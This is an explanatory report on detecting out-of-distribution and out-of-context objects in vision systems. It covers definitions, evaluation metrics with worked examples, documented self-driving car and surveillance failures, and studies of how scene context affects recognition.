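# Out-of-distribution and context-dependent anomaly detection in vision systems

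## What makes an image out of distribution, and what makes it out of context?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when an input differs from the data a machine-learning model was trained on. It belongs to a wider and older subject, anomaly detection, which is the search for patterns that do not conform to expected behaviour. *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009) traces that subject back to nineteenth-century statisticians. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term "out-of-distribution detection" to 2017 and gives two examples of its use. A food classifier should reject a selfie instead of labelling it as a dish, and a driving system should warn the driver and hand over control when it meets objects that were not in its training data.

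*Conditional Compatibility Learning for Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Stricker and Rambach, 2026) uses two photographs of the same runner, one on an athletics track and one on a highway, to introduce a kind of anomaly that the selfie example doesn't cover. The runner looks the same in both, and only the surroundings make the second photograph alarming. Even a model that recognises people and roads without error can have trouble with it. A photograph of an okapi is difficult for a different reason: a model that has learned to recognise people, cars, dogs and horses has no class for it.

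### New classes and new appearances

In-distribution data are, roughly, whatever the training set covers, and everything else is out of distribution (OOD). *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives the example of a training set of cats and dogs, for which foxes, ducks and houses are OOD. A training set can also have gaps, so dogs that look very different from those in the set, such as dogs of a missing breed, are OOD too.

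The two examples correspond to two kinds of shift. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(X), changes, while the chance of each label given the image, P(Y|X), stays the same. Under semantic shift, labels appear that the training data never contained. Both can happen at once. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, illustrate the two shifts with a model trained to recognize dogs from pictures of dogs on grass. A dog in a raincoat against a dark background is covariate shift, and a fox is semantic shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as separate axes, with the example of a driving system that may encounter its first bicycle or familiar traffic at night.

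Formal definitions differ slightly across the literature. Tamang and colleagues define semantic shift as a change in P(Y|X), while Yang and colleagues define it as a change in P(Y). Valdenegro-Toro calls covariate shift "feature shift" and allows it to include images of new classes. The definitions still share the same basic distinction, that semantic shift introduces classes the model never learned and covariate shift changes the look of classes it did learn.

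Most research on OOD detection is about semantic shift. Yang and colleagues explain that people want a classifier to keep working when the lighting or style of an image changes, so it should not reject every such image. But a classifier cannot give the right answer for a class it does not have, so it should reject those images. They make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a model should perhaps refuse anything that departs from its training data.

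OOD images also differ in how far they are from the training data. Near-OOD images resemble the training data and are easily confused with it. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) gives the typical example of a wolf shown to a model trained on dogs. Far-OOD images, such as a handwritten digit shown to the same model, are usually easy to catch. The boundary between near and far is partly a convention. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes how it is drawn in OpenOOD, a widely used collection of benchmarks. For models trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the far group contains digits, house numbers, textures and scenery, all plainly different in content. For models trained on the much more varied ImageNet, OpenOOD groups images by how hard they are to detect, without a strict rule about similarity of meaning, so near-OOD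 images are expected to be harder there.

### Ordinary things in the wrong place

None of this vocabulary fits the runner on the highway very well. An older distinction does. Chandola and colleagues call an item a point anomaly if it is anomalous with respect to the rest of the data, and a contextual anomaly if it is anomalous in a specific context but not otherwise. A cracked tile is a point anomaly, since no bathroom makes the crack normal. A temperature of 35°F is a contextual anomaly in summer and unremarkable in winter. (They also name collective anomalies, in which a group of items is abnormal though each member is ordinary, such as a low heart reading that lasts too long.)

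Chandola and colleagues' definition requires dividing each item's attributes into two kinds. Contextual attributes give the setting, such as the date, and behavioural attributes describe what happened there, such as the temperature. The same behaviour can then be normal in one context and anomalous in another. Somebody has to specify the context when setting up the problem, and Chandola and colleagues warn that this is hard in some domains. Images are surely one of them, because a photograph is a grid of pixels with no labels to show which ones belong to the setting.

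Psychologists had already worked out what such a column might hold. Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, proposed that five relations between an object and its surroundings are enough to tell a coherent scene from a display of unrelated things. They illustrated each by breaking it with a fire hydrant:

- Support: objects tend to rest on surfaces. The hydrant floats in the air.
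- Interposition: an opaque object hides what lies behind it. A building in the background passes through the hydrant.
- Probability: objects turn up in some scenes and not in others. The hydrant stands in a kitchen.
- Position: an object that belongs in a scene still has its usual places there. The hydrant sits on top of a mailbox in a street.
- Size: objects have familiar sizes relative to one another. The hydrant is larger than a building.

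Support and interposition are physical relations, and a viewer could in principle notice a violation without knowing what the object is. The three psychologists concede that meaning matters even here, because birds and balloons may float. The other three relations are semantic, since a viewer must recognise a hydrant to judge that it is too big or in the wrong room. All five concern the arrangement of well-formed objects. Turning an object upside down was the most popular candidate for a sixth relation, but it did not qualify because it changes the features people use to identify the object.

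A detector needs different information to find violations of probability and violations of position. From a list of the objects in a picture, it can tell that a hydrant does not belong with a sink, a stove and a frying pan. Biederman illustrated probability in an earlier chapter with a bassinet and a service station. A list is not enough to detect that a hydrant on a mailbox is out of place, because streets contain both, so the detector also needs to represent where objects are relative to one another. An out-of-context object, the most common kind of context-dependent anomaly, may violate any of the five relations.

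Such violations also affect human recognition. Biederman and colleagues showed 96 students 247 drawn scenes for 150 milliseconds each and asked whether a named object had been at a marked spot. The students missed 24.9% of the objects in normal positions and 45.0% of those that broke a relation. Detection worsened as objects broke more relations, with d′, a measure of sensitivity that allows for guessing, falling from 1.62 with no violation to 0.54 with three. Violations of interposition were the only ones that did not impair detection. Students detected an ordinary object elsewhere in the same scene as easily as in a scene without a violation, so the odd object had not impaired their understanding of the scene as a whole.

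Place is only one kind of context. Chandola and colleagues describe a shopper who spends $100 in a normal week and $1,000 in Christmas week, so spending $1,000 in a week in July would be anomalous. *Out of Context* (Wilkinghoff, Madan and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a person in a museum gallery. Whether the museum is open depends on the hour and the museum's rules. At night, a member of staff on patrol is normal but a stranger is not. During opening hours, a visitor kneeling is normal but a member of staff kneeling is suspicious. Other objects can also supply context, since a lit candle is harmless on a dinner table but dangerous beside an open can of petrol. So can an event, since a runner on the highway is normal on the day of a marathon. Some of these facts are visible in the image, but others, such as the hour or the museum's rules, often have to come from outside it.

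### Rare overall and rare for the setting

Many detectors rest on some version of the idea that anomalies are rare. Valdenegro-Toro gives the textbook form: estimate how probable each input x is under the training data, and use −log p(x) as a score, so that rarer inputs score higher. The trouble lies in what p(x) averages over. Wilkinghoff and colleagues write it as

p(x) = ∫ p(x|c) p(c) dc

where c is the context, p(c) is how common that context is, and p(x|c) is how common x is within it. The integral adds up the contexts, each weighted by its share of the data.

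Suppose half of all training images show tracks and half show highways, and runners appear in 60% of the track images and 0.2% of the highway images. The overall probability of a runner is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.301, or about 30%. A detector that flags only objects that are rare overall would not flag a runner anywhere, even on a highway.

The opposite error is just as easy to produce. Let snow days make up 1% of a road camera's images, and let a snowplough appear in 30% of those and in no others. Its overall probability is 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003, or 0.3%. The same detector now raises an alarm at a snowplough clearing snow. With natural logarithms, the scores come out like this:

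| Case | Overall probability | Score from overall rarity | Probability in its context | Score from rarity in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner on a highway | 30.1% | 1.2 | 0.2% | 6.2 |
| Snowplough on a snow day | 0.3% | 5.8 | 30% | 1.2 |

With a threshold of 4, overall rarity gets both cases wrong and rarity in context gets both right.

A detector that models whole photographs would, to some degree, notice the odd combination of a runner and a highway, which makes up only 0.1% of the images in the first example. But a combination can also be rare merely because its setting is rare. The snowplough in snow makes up 0.3% of the second set, and if snow days were ten times rarer, it would make up 0.03%. It would then score as more anomalous than the runner on the highway, although there is nothing strange about a snowplough in snow.

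No one can recover the missing information from the total, either. If runners appeared in 30.1% of track images and 30.1% of highway images, the overall figure would be the same, but a runner on a highway would be routine. Wilkinghoff and colleagues note more generally that many different sets of contexts can produce the same p(x), and conclude that anomaly detection as a whole should be conditional. But even the conditional figure measures only frequency, and some rare things don't call for an alarm. For example, herons are rare on running tracks, but few operators would want to be alerted to one.

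### Where the two categories overlap

An image is out of distribution when it differs from the model's training data, and out of context when something in it doesn't fit the scene. An image can be either, both or neither. If a model was trained without images of okapis, an okapi in a forest is out of distribution but in context, while an okapi on a highway is both out of distribution and out of context. A runner on a foggy track is also in context, but the fog is a covariate shift if the training images were taken in clear weather.

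The image of the runner on the highway is the one an operator most needs to know about, but whether it is OOD depends on the definition. Most of the field defines OOD as having a new label, which makes the image in distribution because it contains only known classes. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) counts changes of background as covariate shift, which could make the image OOD. If 0.2% of the highway images in the training data had runners in them, the image is in distribution in the strictest sense, because the process that generated the training data occasionally produces one like it.

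Calling the runner on the highway a covariate shift also suggests the wrong response. A model that sees a dog in a raincoat should answer "dog" without raising an alarm, but one that sees the runner should both recognise the runner and raise an alarm. These two aims can conflict. Engineers often train models to ignore variation in the surroundings, and Wilkinghoff and colleagues caution that ignoring all of it may remove the structure that separates a change of context from an anomaly. Yang and colleagues leave contextual anomalies out of their survey, remarking that these often occur in time-series tasks, so the survey has no category for the runner.

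With some newer models, "out of distribution" no longer refers to the training data. Neural networks represent an image, a region or a text as an embedding, a list of numbers, and similar inputs get similar embeddings. CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, uses the same embedding space for both, so a user can compare a photograph with the words "a photo of a dog". A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text, though some papers also use the term for CLIP. CLIP's training data are so broad that hardly any everyday object is new to it. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, therefore report that with CLIP, an image is now considered OOD if it belongs to none of the classes the user names. An okapi is OOD if the list omits okapis, even if CLIP saw okapis in training. A runner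 on a highway is in distribution if the list includes "runner", even though the setting is unusual.

### Scores, thresholds and metrics

Whatever a detector looks for, it nearly always reports a single number, the anomaly score, and the system raises an alarm when that score reaches a chosen threshold. Chandola and colleagues prefer scores to yes-or-no labels because an analyst can set the threshold to suit the application. The direction of the score varies between papers. Valdenegro-Toro gives higher scores to images more likely to be anomalous, while *Vision Also You Need* gives higher scores to normal images.

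A single anomaly score does not identify the type of anomaly. Jaziri and colleagues tested several detectors on models trained on CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset similar to CIFAR-100. The scores separated normal images from abnormal ones well, but they overlapped heavily across different kinds of abnormal image, such as flipped photographs and pictures of butterflies.

Six invented images are enough to show how researchers grade a set of scores. Higher means more anomalous.

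| Image | Truth | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|
| Okapi in a forest | anomaly | 0.9 |
| Runner on a track in heavy rain | normal | 0.7 |
| Runner on a highway | anomaly | 0.6 |
| Cars on a highway | normal | 0.4 |
| Horse in a field | normal | 0.3 |
| Runner on a track | normal | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags both anomalies but also raises one false alarm, for the runner in the rain. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes the false alarm, but the detector then misses the runner on the highway. Since the right compromise depends on the application, researchers mostly use metrics that do not require choosing one threshold.

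AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal image. Two anomalies and four normal images make eight pairs. The okapi scores higher than all four normal images, and the highway runner scores higher than all but the runner in the rain, so AUROC is 7/8, or 87.5%. Random guessing gives 50%. Even when AUROC is high, individual images can be scored badly. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits, tested it on pictures of clothing and scored each image by the uncertainty of the network's prediction. AUROC was 0.97, yet some garments received very low uncertainty and some malformed digits received very high uncertainty.

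FPR95 evaluates a detector at a single threshold, one low enough to catch 95% of the anomalies. It is the share of normal images wrongly flagged at that threshold, so lower is better. With only two anomalies, catching 95% means catching both, so the threshold has to drop to 0.6. One normal image in four scores above 0.6, so FPR95 is 25%.

Much of the OOD literature computes this metric the other way round, so FPR95 figures from different papers may not be comparable. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) and *ProtoGCD* (2025) all treat normal images as the positives. Their FPR95 is the share of anomalies that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the normal images, so a "false positive" in these papers is a missed anomaly. On the six images, accepting all four normal ones means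 accepting scores up to 0.7. The detector then also accepts the highway runner, one of the two anomalies, so FPR95 is 50%, compared with 25% when anomalies are the positives. AUROC does not have this problem, because swapping the roles and reversing the scores leaves it unchanged.

Average precision measures how many of the alarms are correct. Going down the list from the top, we compute at each anomaly the share of images so far that are anomalies. This share is 1 out of 1 at the okapi and 2 out of 3 at the highway runner, so the average precision is their mean, 83.3%. Many papers report the closely related area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Some report it twice, as AUPR-In with normal images as the positives and as AUPR-Out with anomalies as the positives.

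Unlike AUROC and FPR95, average precision depends on how common anomalies are. If each normal image is replaced with ten copies that have the same score, AUROC stays at 87.5% and FPR95 at 25%, but the highway runner drops to twelfth in the list, behind ten rainy runners, and average precision falls to 58.3%. *Image-based OoD-Detector Principles on Graph-based Input Data in Human Action Recognition* (2020) counts this sensitivity as an advantage, and it probably is one for a system whose alarms go to a human operator. But it makes figures from different test sets hard to compare. In the set of real photographs on which Mishra and colleagues report AUROC and average precision, 479 of 1,026 images are anomalous, so random scores would give an average precision of about 47%. On a road camera with one anomaly in ten thousand images, they would give about 0.01%.

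## What has gone wrong when deployed vision systems met unexpected scenes?

Self-driving cars have the best-documented failures, because US manufacturers must describe safety defects to the regulator and crash investigators can obtain a car's logs. A self-driving car has to recognise what is around it, predict how each thing will move and choose a response, and any of these steps can fail in an unexpected scene. The cars use laser and radar sensors as well as cameras, so their failures aren't purely visual.

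In the official files, nobody ran an anomaly detector on the recorded data to test whether it would have prevented any of these incidents. The judgements below about prevention are therefore inferences from what each system had sensed and what it did next.

### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit by street lights. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in its *Vehicle Automation Report*.

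The software sorted every detected object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", and used the class to predict how the object would move. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. It treated an "other" object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. It assigned pedestrians a goal only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could project a path from a pedestrian's speed, but only while it kept classifying the object as a pedestrian. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using that object's earlier positions.

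| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
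| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, this was because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the design did not account for jaywalkers. The software planned a path around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible. It then detected an emergency and, as designed, held back its braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. When the delay ended, the car could not avoid her within its braking limits. For that situation, Uber had designed it to sound a warning and slow down gradually rather than brake hard to soften the impact, and it hit her at 39 mph.

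Recognition, prediction and response all failed when Uber's automated test vehicle hit a pedestrian. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) nevertheless gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The NTSB also criticised Uber for switching off Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it, and for poorly managing the known limits of its software.

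A person walking across a road is an ordinary sight, but this woman was in an unusual place. In Biederman and colleagues' terms, she violated position. Uber's engineers had in effect built the contextual expectation that people cross at crosswalks into the software, but had given it no way to raise an alarm when someone crossed elsewhere. The software had a label for objects it could not identify, but it treated most of them as harmless.

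An anomaly detector could have helped by flagging an object whose classification kept changing as it moved sideways across lanes of traffic. The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and how fast braking could build up to 5 m/s³, so a car travelling at 45 mph needed about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. Radar had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, so an alarm within the next 2.5 seconds would have left room to stop, even with the one-second pause. But the car would have had to brake in response to the alarm, and Uber was already worried about braking for false alarms.

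Uber eventually changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed and to brake without first pausing. It reported that, in its own simulation using sensor data from the crash, the new version would have identified a pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The new version contained other changes, so the simulation doesn't show which change mattered most.

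In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In most of them, another vehicle hit the test car. In one of the two cases where the test car hit something, it struck a familiar object in the wrong position, a bent bicycle-lane bollard sticking out into the car's lane.

### A pickup facing backwards

The later cases all involve Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. Waymo reports defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Because Waymo owns all the affected cars, a "recall" here usually means new software or new limits on where the cars may drive.

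On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight in a turn lane while pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car came up from behind in that next lane, and its front left side struck the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car struck the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured nobody.

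Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to a wrong prediction of how the towed pickup would move. Waymo's chief safety officer blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck, according to the Washington Examiner's *Self-driving taxi company recalls software after crashes in Phoenix*. Waymo does not give the path its software predicted, but the software probably expected the pickup to go where its wheels pointed rather than where the tow truck pulled it.

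A context-aware detector could probably have helped more in this case than in any of the others. Tow trucks and pickups are both common, so a detector looking for unfamiliar objects might well have ignored them. A detector that represented how the two were arranged could have flagged a pickup travelling tail first, at an angle, at a fixed distance behind another truck. It might have been enough to run a simpler check that treats the software's predictions as unreliable when a vehicle keeps turning up where it was not predicted to be. The right response was also easy, since the car only had to drop back.

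Waymo calls the configuration exceptionally rare, but two of its cars hit the same truck within minutes of each other. The cars presumably ran much the same software, so the second had little chance of doing better than the first. A rare scene can therefore cause the same failure in every car in a fleet that encounters it.

### Stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm, and other drivers must wait. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car approached a stopped bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and down the road past the extended stop arm. NHTSA judged that similar incidents had probably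 happened before, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that detected school buses with their signals on and stopped or began to stop, but then sometimes drove on. The software was also designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. After a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it predicted other road users' intentions, it sometimes classified the car as being in the bus's way and drove on to clear the path. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions. In November 2025 it updated all 3,067 affected cars so that clearing the path no longer took priority over staying stopped for a bus with its signals on.

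The error began in prediction, and badly ordered priorities made it dangerous. An anomaly detector would have helped little, because a school bus with flashing lights is ordinary on a weekday morning and the car had already responded to it correctly before changing course.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

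Here the car behaved much as a designer of anomaly detectors would want. It stopped, referred a doubtful case to a human assistant and waited for the reply, but the reply was wrong. A better detector would have changed the outcome only if it had also given the assistant better evidence, or given the car some indication that the answer might be wrong.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether an earlier remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. That alone does not prove that the fix failed to correct the original fault, because the faulty release was in broad use for only about two months, much less time than has passed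 since the fix, and the Austin case shows that a car can pass a bus for another reason. The query is meant to establish the causes. Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), but citations are a partial measure because a car can pass a bus without receiving one.

### Water the car had already detected

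On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and carried on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, on faster roads, they may slow but not stop after detecting such water.

This is the clearest response failure in the set. The software already had the information that something was wrong with the road, so an anomaly detector's alarm would only have repeated it, even though people often cite flooded roads as a reason to build such detectors. A better estimate of whether the car could get through might have helped, as might a rule that the car should stop when that estimate is uncertain.

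Waymo's interim remedy relied on weather controls and map changes rather than perception. On the day of the incident, the company began using them to keep its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall in May. The interim remedy is a reasonable precaution, but it protects the cars only from floods that somebody can anticipate.

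### Closed freeway lanes

The most prominent recognition failures are in a recall from June 2026. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of incidents. In six incidents in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, a car failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them into a planned construction zone. In the San Francisco Bay Area, on 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way.

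Waymo says the software in the Bay Area cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. An anomaly alarm triggered by the odd arrangement of cones might help with the first problem. The second requires changing the software's priorities, because it had already detected the cones and ranked another hazard as worse.

The Phoenix incidents look like better candidates, since the cars missed the signs altogether. But the closures were planned, so the missing context existed outside the image, like the museum's opening hours in the example from Wilkinghoff and colleagues. Waymo responded partly by identifying planned construction zones more reliably before its cars reached them. The new software was also better at recognising such zones, gave them higher priority, and reduced speed when the car detected that it may be in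 one. That last change makes an uncertain detection useful, because slowing down for a construction zone that isn't there does much less harm than an emergency stop.

Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June 2026 and finished installing the software on 29 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), the department pointed to three cars that had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. It also pointed to a car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles during a traffic break, in which officers hold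 back traffic behind them. Rivers adds that this car briefly drove onto the shoulder.

Waymo then halted freeway driving nationwide and issued a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles. In late November it was still working on a remedy. The company reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. The first fix did not eliminate these errors, and outsiders cannot tell whether it made them less frequent without knowing how far the cars drove on freeways before and after June.

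A second recall, filed on the same day, concerned intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions before the officer was temporarily obstructed. If the obstruction hid the officer from the car, the relevant context was a gesture made moments earlier, and a detector that examined only the current image would have classified the scene as an ordinary intersection.

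### False alarms

These incidents are all reasons for more caution, but too much caution can also cause problems. Engineers who expect false alarms may design a system that delays its response to real ones, as Uber did with its one-second pause. After the crash, Uber removed the pause and told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so this is weak evidence about faster or more varied roads.

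A false alarm can also do harm directly. In October 2025 an AI gun-detection system monitoring the cameras at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, raised an alert about a 16-year-old student who had been holding a bag of crisps. The school district's security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it, but the principal did not realise this and reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called for support. Armed police handcuffed and searched the student and found no weapon.

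The Baltimore County system mistook a teenager's bag of crisps for a gun. This was a misidentified object rather than a context violation, since eating crisps outside a school is ordinary. The case still bears on context-dependent detection because the harm came from what people did after the alert. The reviewers were right, but their decision did not reach the person who needed it. In Austin, a human reviewer gave the wrong answer and the car acted on it. Human review of alarms is a common safeguard, and it failed in both places for reasons that benchmark scores don't measure. How often false alarms occur also depends on how rare real anomalies are, so a system that watches many cameras all day can produce many false alarms even with a low error rate.

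ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design is inadequate for the situation. It classifies driving scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not. Developers are expected to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and keep monitoring vehicles after release. The standard leaves open whether a vehicle should carry an anomaly detector. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning comes closer to asking for one. Applicants should define the conditions in which a system is meant to operate, monitor whether its inputs stay within the range and distribution for which they can guarantee its performance, and alert users when inputs fall outside these limits. Whether such monitoring catches context-dependent anomalies depends largely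 on how an applicant describes the operating conditions. A description that lists pedestrians, bicycles and unmarked stretches of road separately would cover everything in the Tempe scene, and a monitor built on it could have raised no alert.

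## Why do vision models misread objects in unexpected settings?

Uber's engineers hand-coded into their software the expectation that pedestrians use crosswalks. A neural network learns such expectations from its training images. If most cows in those images stand on grass, grass becomes evidence for a cow. This makes the network more accurate on ordinary photographs and less accurate on photographs of cows at the beach.

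### Context as evidence

A recogniser that has to decide whether an object is present can use two kinds of evidence: the pixels where the object might be, and the rest of the scene. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine them:

P(O|x,c) / P(not O|x,c) = [P(O|c) / P(not O|c)] × [P(x|O) / P(x|not O)]

Here O means that the object is present, c is the scene and x is the pixels in the region. The first factor on the right is the odds of finding the object in such a scene, before anyone examines the region. The second factor, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable those pixels are if the object is there than if it isn't. This form of the rule assumes that the object looks the same in every scene.

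Suppose fire hydrants appear in 10% of street photographs and in one kitchen photograph in 10,000, and a blurred red shape is 20 times as likely when a hydrant is present. In a street photograph, the shape raises the odds of a hydrant from 1:9 to 20:9, a probability of 69%. In a kitchen photograph, it raises them from 1:9,999 to 20:9,999, or 0.2%. Suppose also that 95% of kitchen photographs show a sink, and that a poor view of one kitchen without a sink gives only weak evidence that the sink is missing.

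| Case | Chance from the scene | Likelihood ratio | Combined chance | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred hydrant in a street | 10% | 20 | 69% | yes, correct |
| Blurred hydrant in a kitchen | 0.01% | 20 | 0.2% | no, a miss |
| Sharp hydrant in a kitchen | 0.01% | 100,000 | 91% | yes, correct |
| Kitchen without a sink, poor view | 95% | 1/4 | 83% | yes, a false report |

A recogniser can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still miss a blurred fire hydrant in a kitchen. Kettles and fire extinguishers far outnumber hydrants in kitchens, so a blurred red shape there is almost never a hydrant. But a recogniser that gives the scene more weight than Bayes' rule allows may miss even a sharp hydrant. A better camera would help with blurred objects, but it would not correct this overweighting.

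Neural networks don't keep an object's features separate from those of its surroundings. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, describe an object detector that labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. When they blanked everything outside the detector's box around the cat, the label stayed the same. When they also blanked the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat, the label changed to "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog". The cat's pixels were the same throughout, so the detector was using features from the cat's surroundings to classify it.

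### New backgrounds and pasted objects

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured how much recognition depends on a familiar background. They trained an animal classifier on 13,553 images from camera traps (fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion) at ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on images from other days at the same locations and from nine new locations. The error rate rose from 19.06% at the old locations to 41.04% at the new ones. On images cropped to the animal, it rose from 8.14% to 19.56%.

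The animals in these images were in their normal habitat, so this is covariate shift rather than a violation of context. The camera type, angle and lighting could also change with the location. Cropping removed more than half of the errors, which suggests that the background mattered, but it also made the animal larger in the network's input. Beery and colleagues give a more direct example of a context violation, though only as an illustration. A commercial labelling service recognised a cow in a pasture with 99% confidence but did not include "cow" in its top five labels for either of two photographs of cows by the sea.

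Rosenfeld and his co-authors put objects in unexpected settings by pasting them into photographs. As they moved an elephant around a photograph of a living room, a leading detector sometimes missed it and once labelled it a chair. The detector also missed a cup and a book it had previously found, and relabelled a chair as a couch. They then slid pasted objects across 29 photographs in small steps. By a fairly loose criterion, the pasted object changed the detection of the original objects at 20.6% of all positions, and at 4.5% of positions where it overlapped none of them.

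Most of the disturbance therefore came from covering things up. Copying an object to another place in its own photograph also caused errors, even though the object belonged in that scene. Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that pasting leaves abrupt edges of a kind that may be absent from the detectors' training data. The elephant example doesn't separate the effect of an odd setting from the effect of a crude edit.

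Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Pigs Fly*, avoided the edges by rendering whole rooms in a 3D simulator. Their 15,773 images show objects from 36 classes in six conditions:

- in a normal place
- with the surroundings replaced by grey or noise
- lifted 25 cm into the air
- in an unlikely place, such as a microwave in a bathroom
- both unsupported and in an unlikely place
- enlarged to two, three or four times normal size

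They recruited about 400 people per experiment. Each person saw a box marking the object's position, then saw the image for 200 milliseconds and typed a word for the object.

Normal surroundings helped people recognise objects, especially small ones, and each kind of violation reduced accuracy. Small objects that were both unsupported and in an unlikely place were harder to name than the same kind of object with no surroundings. Enlarging an object also reduced accuracy, even though larger objects are normally easier to recognise. These results agree with the experiments by Biederman and colleagues, but the renderings allowed much closer control over what changed.

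Bomatter and colleagues also built CRTNet, a network that makes separate predictions from the object alone and from the object together with the scene. It averages the two, giving the object-only prediction more weight when that prediction has high confidence. They compared CRTNet with people and with DenseNet, a standard network that received only the cropped object, on an earlier set of photographs. The table gives the percentage of objects named correctly for objects about two degrees across, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length.

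| Surroundings | People | CRTNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 66.8 | 78.4 | 45.4 |
| Pasted into a fitting scene | 48.6 | 81.4 | 42.3 |
| Almost none | 38.9 | 56.7 | 46.4 |
| Pasted into an unfitting scene | 22.3 | 41.2 | 39.7 |

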